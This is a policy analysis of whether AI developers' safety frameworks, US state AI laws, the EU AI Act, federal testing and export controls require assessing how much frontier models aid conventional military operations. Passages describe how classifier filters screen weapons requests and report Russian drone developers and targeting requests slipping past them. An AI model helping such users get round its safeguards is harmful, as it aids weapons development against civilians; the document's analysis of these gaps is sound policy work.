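Anthropic once set a threshold for help to states. Version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the CBRN work of "moderately resourced state programs", for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing processes. The working definition was narrower, covering a model that could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected to respond with its fourth tier of safeguards, which it had not yet specified.

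In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the state programmes with "threat actors" and gave moderately resourced teams with expert backing as an example. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold and limited it to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold again in May 2026. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. The damage would have to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top universities. Anthropic (2026) explained the revision in its change log only as a way to track the threat better.

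A small state's weapons programme could still meet that description. A great power that already employs such specialists fits it poorly, because it does not need a model to stand in for them.

None of these versions covered conventional arms, but the 2025 threshold is a useful precedent because it specified a kind of recipient, a starting level of skill and a level to reach. A threshold for conventional arms could describe a brigade's staff using a model to match the targeting output of a much larger headquarters at the same accuracy. Deciding how to respond to such a result would be harder than measuring it, because Anthropic might be glad that an ally's brigade had improved.

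Anthropic also now commits to less when a model crosses a threshold. Under the first version of its policy, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic added conventional weapons to this policy, it would have a fairly clear duty to assess them but a much weaker duty to act on the results.

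### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests for signs that it has reached one of these levels. An internal group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

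The cybersecurity category shows how much a threshold can matter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, which made stronger safeguards compulsory under the company's own rules. If Astra had proved equally good at finding artillery positions, the framework would have required no response. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

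OpenAI has a second tier of "research categories" for dangers that it studies but doesn't yet track in full. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this tier. It argued that a bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment as well as information, and that nobody can study the subject properly without access to classified material. It planned to ask US national security officials how best to assess the risk. Secrecy would also hinder part of any assessment of conventional military uplift, since the performance of modern missiles and sensors is often secret.

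A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Its definition of risk is broad enough to include some conventional attacks. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An air strike on a crowded building can kill more than 50 people, so the risk of a model helping to select the building would seem to qualify. But OpenAI currently applies the definition to only four categories: cyberattack, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

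The other large Western developers chose similar domains in their 2025 frameworks: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that year.

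| Framework | Main risk domains | Actors assumed | Threshold for conventional weapons or help to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams; the AI itself | Names weapons development but tests only AI research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Novices; experts; the AI itself | None |
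| OpenAI, Governance | Cyber; CBRN; manipulation; loss of control | Novices; small organisations; experts; the AI itself | None |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Actors with low to medium resources (for CBRN); the AI itself | None |
| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Actors with low, moderate or high skill | None |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Malicious actors; the AI itself | None |
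| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Non-experts (CBRN); moderately skilled attackers (cyber) | None |
| xAI | CBRN and cyber misuse; loss of control | Malicious users; the AI itself | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyber; biological; manipulation; loss of control | Malicious users; the AI itself | None |

The lists resemble one another partly because developers borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a source for its criteria and says its own reporting system parallels Anthropic's. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had chosen its priorities using commissioned research, expert advice, forecasts and talks with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Many companies leave out conventional weapons, but this is weaker evidence for leaving them out than it would be if each company had decided independently.

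States appear elsewhere in Anthropic's policy, mostly as possible attackers. But Anthropic also recommends to the industry that, once AI can automate research in key fields, a developer should be able to argue strongly that no user, including teams backed by "top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Read literally, this would include the developer's own government. However, most help with conventional warfare would fall well short of what Anthropic calls catastrophic.

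### Does conventional uplift meet OpenAI's criteria?

Developers have given some reasons for their choice of domains. Anthropic argued in 2025 that help with CBRN weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to do damage with them, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. It was less sure about cyberattack, which it listed for further study. It said that capabilities on this list might not need strong safeguards if, for example, they were also useful for defence. Much conventional military help, like help with cyberattack, can also be used for defence.

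OpenAI uses a more explicit test, tracking a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Its framework does not include conventional military uplift, but such uplift meets more of these criteria than the omission suggests.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if one can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. Such a path is easy to identify for conventional military uplift. A model helps a headquarters find more targets, the air force strikes them, and people die. Armies already use models to find targets, so this path is less speculative than many of the paths to biological weapons.

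Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Many wars exceed that. If a model raised a war's death toll from 30,000 to 33,000, the additional deaths alone would count as severe harm. The criterion requires only a plausible route to such harm, and there clearly is one, even though the same model might instead shorten the war or help commanders avoid harming civilians.

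It is harder to measure uplift the way OpenAI wants, with evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. Anthropic's drone and geolocation tests show that a developer can score parts of the work without classified data, but the scores are only loosely linked to deaths in war, which also depend on an army's sensors, ammunition and rules for opening fire. Biological tests have a similar weakness, since they measure how well a model answers laboratory questions, not whether anyone becomes ill. A rough proxy for weapon design therefore seems achievable. There is not yet an equally good one for operational planning, since the War College examiners and *Mil-SCORE* gave models from the same families such different ratings.

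The "net new" criterion is the most difficult. The outcome must have been impossible with the tools of about 2021, but OpenAI also counts outcomes that were impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost. Whether an outcome is net new therefore depends on how one describes it. The United States could bomb thousands of targets in 2021, so "a major power kills thousands from the air" is not new. "A small armed group builds accurate guided drones without hiring engineers" might be. "A major power strikes 1,000 targets in a day with a tenth of the usual staff" might also be, if someone could show that the frontier model made the difference, but the evidence from Maven doesn't show that.

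Conventional uplift meets the last criterion for each strike, and only arguably for a whole campaign. A missile's victims die at once, and nobody can undo it. But thousands of deaths in a conventional war usually accumulate over weeks, during which a government can change its rules or a developer can withdraw its model. Those steps would not stop an engineered pathogen that was already spreading widely.

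On this reading, the case for tracking conventional uplift is fairly strong when the recipient is an armed group or a poorly equipped state. The case is weakest for rich states that already have good tools, even though they are the most likely to buy frontier models for military use. It is easier to argue for a research category, which only requires that a capability have the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm while OpenAI studies the threat and how to measure it.

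None of the five criteria concerns whether the user has a right to cause the harm. OpenAI considers users when it judges its safeguards, and one argument it accepts, which it calls "trust-based access", is that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that creates the risk. This argument works well for a vaccine laboratory, because a trustworthy laboratory will not release a pathogen, but badly for an army, which may be entirely trustworthy and still buy the model to kill enemy soldiers more efficiently. OpenAI would have to decide whether those deaths count as severe harm, which the framework does not specify.

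OpenAI could also treat conventional weapons as it treated political persuasion. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework, saying it did not fit the criteria, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. That choice is coherent, but usage rules govern what customers may do and don't require OpenAI to assess how much its models add to a state's military capability.

### The case against the focus on CBRN

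Khlaaf, West and Whittaker regard the usual choice of domains as a serious mistake. They argued in *Mind the Gap* that the CBRN focus hid the military uses of AI that already endanger civilians, and had led policymakers towards remedies such as limits based on the computing power used in training, or controls on releasing a model's weights (its trained parameters). These remedies do little about a targeting system that an army builds from an ordinary commercial model. Commercial models also learn from vast amounts of personal data, which could help an adversary to identify and locate people. An army that builds on such a model inherits its weaknesses, including any misleading material that an enemy may have planted in the public data used for training.

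Later evidence supports much of this. In Anthropic's 2026 test, general-purpose models located Twitter users from their posts, and language models have become part of Maven. Since 2024, Anthropic has narrowed the list of weapons in its policy from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons only.

Even so, assessing uplift would address only some of these concerns. Khlaaf and colleagues worry a great deal about unreliable systems. A model that made a headquarters no faster but led it to mistake civilians for fighters would provide no uplift, yet it would be the kind of system they fear. Someone would have to measure errors and security flaws separately.

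Developers can reasonably reply that a pandemic might kill millions of people, which no targeting tool could do by itself. The strength of this reply depends on probabilities that nobody knows well. If a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year, which is worse than a targeting tool that reliably causes 500 wrongful deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to 200, and the targeting tool is worse. Someone especially averse to extreme disasters might still put the pandemic first.

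Developers could also argue that military uplift is hard for them to measure. They can pay biologists to judge whether a model's advice would work, but they usually cannot see an army's targets, its classified data or the results of its strikes. This is a strong objection to making developers solely responsible for assessing military systems in use, but a much weaker one to testing a model's general skills before release. Developers could also follow OpenAI's approach to nuclear weapons, keeping the danger on their list and seeking help from people with security clearance.

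The most practical defence of leaving conventional warfare off the list is that resources are limited. Every added domain needs specialists, tests and safeguards, and a company that spreads its staff over 12 dangers may handle the worst ones badly. Starting with biology made sense in 2024, when models were much weaker at long technical tasks. But by September 2026, Anthropic had enough staff to build and publish a set of conventional warfare tests. Together, these defences justify giving pandemics a higher priority than targeting, but they don't justify leaving conventional warfare out entirely, especially when developers could put it in a research category that takes few resources.

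### Tests and filters outside the frameworks

Much of what developers do about conventional weapons falls outside their safety frameworks. Anthropic's September 2026 tests are the clearest example. No threshold in its policy required them, and no score would have triggered a particular safeguard.

Anthropic's investigators also treat conventional weapons as a separate subject. AsiaOne's *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026) lists conventional weapons first in its summary of the misuse report, ahead of categories that AI developers have given far more attention. Anthropic carries out these investigations regularly, and The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the September report as one of a continuing series.

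Anthropic's filters against weapons development are classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and flag or stop forbidden material. Anthropic's October 2024 plan for its CBRN safeguards describes how such a system can work. One classifier scores an answer while the main model is still writing it, so the system can interrupt a dangerous reply. In slower checks afterwards, an inexpensive model scans conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, and human reviewers decide the difficult cases.

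Work on conventional weapons is harder for such filters to detect. According to The Insider, the Russian drone developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test their software. Code that keeps a drone's camera pointed at a moving vehicle looks much the same whether the drone is filming or carrying explosives. A classifier strict enough to catch weapons makers who describe their work vaguely would also block many harmless robotics projects.

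The filters also seem to miss much of the help that armies want. No developer's filter blocked Vals AI's requests to mark targets in drone and satellite pictures, which suggests that targeting had little protection beyond the models' own refusals. This result does not show that Anthropic's classifiers fail at their own task, because they deal with weapons development rather than targeting.

In its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its filters for chemical and biological weapons. It has made no such promise about its filters for conventional weapons, so it could weaken them without breaking the policy unless a Risk Report described them as a safeguard against catastrophic risk. In that case, the company would have to keep them or report significant changes.

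OpenAI does something similar on a smaller scale, at least in what it has published. In its explanation of the nuclear category, it says it builds safeguards against high-risk requests about building weapons and tests how well its models refuse them. These tests measure how often a model declines to help, but not how useful its advice is when it does help.

All this work is directed against people who are not supposed to have the help. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) presents Anthropic's findings as evidence of how hostile actors exploit commercial American services despite the safeguards. An approved military customer, however, is permitted to have the help. Anthropic's safeguards for chemical and biological weapons allow trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers. In its 2024 plan, the company said it would vet these users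 for their overall trustworthiness and for how beneficial their purpose was. Anthropic could vet a defence ministry in the same way, which would at least oblige someone to consider who is asking and why. But the ministry could pass on both counts before anyone had measured how much the model would change its rate of strikes.

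## Do AI laws require anyone to assess it?

None of the main AI laws in the United States and the European Union explicitly requires developers to assess conventional military uplift. Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but only for a short list of dangers. The EU's wording is broader and could cover some conventional weapons. American federal testers work by agreement with developers, partly under rules the White House has kept secret.

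### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

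What these documents must cover depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, reproduces. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things:

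- giving expert-level help with the creation or release of a CBRN weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". It also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from other sources, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

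SB 53 therefore covers help with a weapon only if the weapon is a CBRN one. Suppose a foreign officer asks a frontier model to propose targets and approves one, and the strike kills 60 civilians. The death toll is above the law's threshold, but SB 53 gives the developer no duty to assess the risk of such a strike, because the weapon was conventional, a person supervised the model, and the model stayed under control.

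The federal exclusion makes little difference to ordinary targeting support, which is already outside the list. If California deleted the exclusion, American officers could still use Claude to rank targets without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The exclusion matters more for cyberattacks, because the definition could otherwise cover US forces letting an AI agent attack an enemy's power grid without supervision. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or unlawful acts by the US government.

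Legislators deliberately narrowed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the federal exclusion among several changes made to answer opponents' concerns. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. SB 53 lacks this catch-all, which might have covered a conventional attack.

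The committee also noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures. A developer chooses the tests and thresholds, but it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. If Anthropic added a threshold for conventional weapons to its framework, California's Attorney General might be able to enforce it. But Anthropic could reply that the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so other promises in the same document are not binding.

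### Could an autonomous weapon count?

The clause on unsupervised conduct comes closest to conventional warfare. It could cover an autonomous weapon, but only if several conditions hold together.

First, the frontier model itself must carry out the attack. Most autonomous weapons run on far smaller software. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest hardware. Even the Russian freelancers' autonomous drone swarm would probably fall outside the clause, because Claude wrote code for the drones but did not fly them. A frontier model that directed the drones from a server during the attack would fit the clause much better.

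For SB 53 to cover a model's conduct, there must also be no meaningful human oversight, a phrase the law does not define. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. A state attorney general could argue that a 20-second check is not meaningful oversight, but a developer could reply that a soldier who was free to refuse did provide it.

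The conduct must also amount to one of the listed crimes. Murder is an unlawful killing, so soldiers who kill enemy soldiers within the laws of war do not commit it. That exemption does not cover deliberate attacks on civilians, or many killings by armed groups, whose members usually lack a soldier's legal immunity. The list includes theft and extortion but not arson or vandalism. If a model acting alone used a drone to burn down an empty $2 billion refinery, the damage would exceed the threshold, but the attack might not be a listed crime.

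Under SB 53, all the harm must come from a single incident, a term the law does not define. If a model directed 400 strikes in a day and each killed two people, 800 people would die, but no single strike would come near the threshold of 50. It is unclear whether the whole day would count as one incident.

An autonomous weapon could meet all these conditions, most plausibly if a foreign army or an armed group let a frontier model carry out a massacre. The developer would then have to assess the risk of such a massacre, but would have no duty to assess how much the model improved the same army's lawful operations, even though conventional uplift consists mostly of such improvements.

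### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate publishes the official text as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 7 July. The state senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same harm thresholds, conduct and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other two.

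| Point | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| Harm in a single incident | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Conduct covered | CBRN help; unsupervised cyberattack or listed crimes; evading control | Same | Same |
| Lawful federal activity | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
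| Gives way to a conflicting federal contract | Yes | No such clause | No such clause in the senate's version |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to publish a risk assessment, the contract would override California's publication rule. New York and Illinois did not copy this exception, although all three states let developers redact published documents to protect national security.

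Illinois added the yearly audit, which the other two states don't require, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must be financially independent of the developer and can see unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so a developer that had never tested its models' ability to help with targeting or weapon design could pass with no deviations.

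New York's new oversight office has more discretion. It can consider requiring more reporting in the interests of safety and transparency, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. It could ask developers what they know about military use, or recommend a wider definition of catastrophic risk, though it cannot change that definition by itself.

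Shoker and Dorsey write that Illinois requires companies to evaluate "broadly defined" catastrophic risks, but that such frameworks have historically left out military decision-support systems. They are right about the omission, but the definition is narrower than they suggest. Even without reading these laws narrowly, developers can leave out a targeting tool that an officer supervises. Shoker and Dorsey also argue that testers should examine the model together with its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of operations. Changing a definition would help less here, because a law addressed to the model's developer can't easily require such testing when the developer controls only the model.

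The short list of dangers predates these laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from 2023, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie note that the order justified the threshold by citing CBRN weapons and cyberattack, and they argue that American policy has never settled what counts as the "weaponization" of AI. Their own definition includes any system that can immediately create a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict, or materially help to do so. It would cover much conventional uplift, including some intelligence analysis and logistics, but regulators who adopted it would still have to decide which advantages were unwelcome.

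### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes is still covered. The preamble justifies the exclusion partly by citing member states' responsibility for national security, and it describes international law as the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force.

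If a French company sells one general-purpose model to banks, schools and the French army, it must meet the Act's requirements for that model because the model is on the civilian market. The Act excludes a targeting tool that the army builds from the model purely for military use. The exclusion probably also covers a separate version that the company trains for the army alone. The wording leaves some doubt, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models they run on.

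Those rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must evaluate the model and assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and its harm must be able to spread at scale. It must also significantly affect the EU market, through either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights.

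Unlike SB 53, the Act does not limit its definition of systemic risk to particular kinds of conduct. An armed group that used a model to build guided drones and attack European cities could plausibly create such a risk. Faster targeting by an army fighting outside Europe fits the definition less well, even if many more people die, because the main effects are not on the EU market.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to assess four specified risks:

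- CBRN weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to the same four categories.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code lists model capabilities for them to consider. One entry covers capabilities for acquiring or proliferating weapons, including non-CBRN weapons. This is probably the closest current AI law comes to a duty to assess conventional uplift. A signatory that takes the entry seriously has to ask whether its model helps people obtain or develop non-CBRN weapons. If it finds a systemic risk, it must analyse that risk and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

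The duty has two large limits. A signatory that concludes at the start that conventional weapons do not pose a systemic risk need not run any tests. The wording also fits the spread of weapons to new actors far better than it fits a government using a model to plan operations with weapons it already owns. But since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission decided that conventional weapons belonged among the systemic risks, it would not need a new law to press developers to assess them.

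The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. The convention requires countries that join it to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence. Countries also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and the countries' democratic institutions. The defence exclusion follows the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which kept national defence out of its work, so it does not reflect a new judgment that military AI was safe or that other rules were adequate.

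### Federal testing in the United States

The US government tests frontier models through a centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and works through voluntary agreements.

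The centre has agreements with five large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Access to such versions would help in studying conventional uplift, because a refusal reveals little about how well the model could have answered.

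Only some of what the centre tests for is public. In 2025 the Commerce Department named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks the centre should concentrate on. When the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that year, it measured programming, cyber skills, scientific knowledge, security weaknesses and censorship, but not targeting or the design of conventional weapons.

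In November 2024, however, the centre's predecessor set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to study the national security risks of AI. The announcement listed "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects for research and testing, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattack. The taskforce brought together people who could assess these capabilities, but the announcement does not oblige them to do so, and their results may be classified.

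President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the arrangement covers the models most capable of cyberattack and gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, was stricter in that it used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report the results of their safety tests.

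CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House completed a detailed framework for the voluntary tests in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it includes conventional weapons. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach and that companies were proposing safety measures to keep their federal contracts. On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

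In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Close ties to the White House may help the centre get the classified data and cooperation from the armed forces that it would need for a military assessment. They would also make it harder for the centre to publish an unwelcome finding about a model that the president's own forces use. The ties would matter much less when the centre assessed an adversary's model, because the White House would have good reason to want an accurate answer.

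### Human-rights due diligence

Rules on business and human rights are based on the harm that a company's activities and customers may cause, rather than on a list of dangerous capabilities. The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should carry out due diligence, which means finding out how they might harm people's rights, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. Due diligence also covers harm directly linked to a company's products through its business relationships, which expressly include relationships with states.

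The principles therefore cover a developer that sells a model to an army. The developer should consider whom the army might kill or detain with the model's help, and in an armed conflict it should also respect the laws of war. If it finds a serious risk, it should use whatever influence it has over the customer, for example by setting contract terms or threatening to withdraw support. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

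Such a study would not have to measure uplift, but it would be much better if it did. Suppose an army with a poor record of protecting civilians makes 50 strikes a day, 10 percent of which wrongly hit civilians. If a model lets it make 200 strikes a day with the same error rate, wrongful strikes rise from 5 to 20 a day. If the model also halves the error rate, they rise only to 10. A developer that looked only at the army's record, or only at the model's accuracy, would miss their combined effect. The principles give developers a good reason to make this calculation, but they are not law, so no court can punish a developer for ignoring them.

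The EU turned part of this standard into law with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. Since cuts in 2026, the directive applies only to very large companies, which must comply from July 2029. It covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It also covers companies from elsewhere with more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, which could include a successful American developer.

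The directive covers a company's suppliers much more fully than its customers. A developer would have to examine the conditions of the workers who label its training data. Among the partners that help deliver a product to customers, the directive covers only those that distribute, transport or store it for the company. It does not cover what customers do with the product. It also excludes downstream partners when the company sells a service, and most developers provide their models as a service. A developer would therefore not have to examine how an army that buys access to its model uses it to choose targets.

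Once a government has authorised the export of weapons or of products under EU dual-use export controls, even the limited duty towards distributors ends. The directive then relies on whatever the licensing officials checked before they approved the sale.

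## What do export and arms-transfer controls ask before a model reaches a foreign military?

Licensing officials can check a sale only if the seller has to apply for a licence. Under American law, a developer can usually let a friendly army use its AI model without applying. Export controls limit what reaches China, Russia and Iran, but they seldom require anyone to work out how much a model would strengthen an ally or a third state. The rules for weapons come closer to requiring this, but they rarely cover a general-purpose model.

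### Item, destination, user and use

The United States controls dual-use products through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The item comes first because the regulations exclude some items, such as most software that its owner has made freely available to the public. Among the items they cover, a control list names the more sensitive ones, such as night-vision cameras, and gives reasons for controlling each, such as national security, regional stability or crime control. The exporter normally classifies its own product, although it can ask the bureau for a ruling. A developer that decides its model is not on the list can therefore act on that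 decision before any official has reviewed the model.

A chart shows which countries each reason for control applies to, so the same camera may need a licence for one country but not for another. Unlisted items can go to most of the world without a licence, but almost nothing can go to Iran, Cuba or North Korea without one. Commerce also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, laboratories and other bodies, and exports to them need a licence even if the items are unlisted. Exports for some military uses also need a licence.

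If an American developer installs its closed model on an allied defence ministry's servers, the weights leave the country, so this is an export in the ordinary sense. But the control list has no entry for model weights, so the developer needs a licence only if the destination, user or use requires one, which is rarely the case for an allied ministry.

If the ministry instead uses the model over the internet, the weights stay in the developer's data centre. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the regulations, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did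 not cover it. Treasury sanctions are a separate barrier, and those on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

The regulations could also apply to a hosted model more narrowly, through its individual answers. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some of a model's answers could qualify. A detailed answer about making a controlled gyroscope would then be an export whenever a foreigner received it, even if general access to the model was not. This theory fits weapon design better than targeting, because a list of buildings to strike is not obviously necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

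Publishing a model's weights generally takes them outside the regulations, and anyone, including China's army, can then download them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they are published, but argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidate is the chips that train and run models.

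| Step | Closed weights sent abroad | Answers over the internet | Published open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Covered, but not on the control list | Traditionally a service, not an export | Outside the regulations |
| Destination | Licence for embargoed countries | No export licence, but sanctions may apply | No licence |
| User | Licence for bodies on the Entity List | No export licence, but sanctions may apply | No licence |
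| Use | Licence for some military uses in certain countries | Ban on knowingly supporting certain countries' military intelligence | Same ban if the developer helps directly |

### When the user is a foreign army

The entries on use come from "catch-all" rules, which cover unlisted items because of what the recipient does. The main military rule requires a licence to send any item covered by the regulations to the armed forces in Russia or Belarus, or for military use in either country. For China and a few other countries, it covers only selected goods and software, and the list has no entry for AI models. The rule defines military use broadly, to include anything that supports the operation, maintenance or production of weapons.

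A stricter rule on military intelligence applies to every item under the regulations, listed or not, and to more countries, including Iran and North Korea. Americans also need a licence to support these countries' military-intelligence bodies, even if they export nothing. A company that knowingly ran a hosted model for Chinese military intelligence would probably break this rule, whether or not remote access counts as an export.

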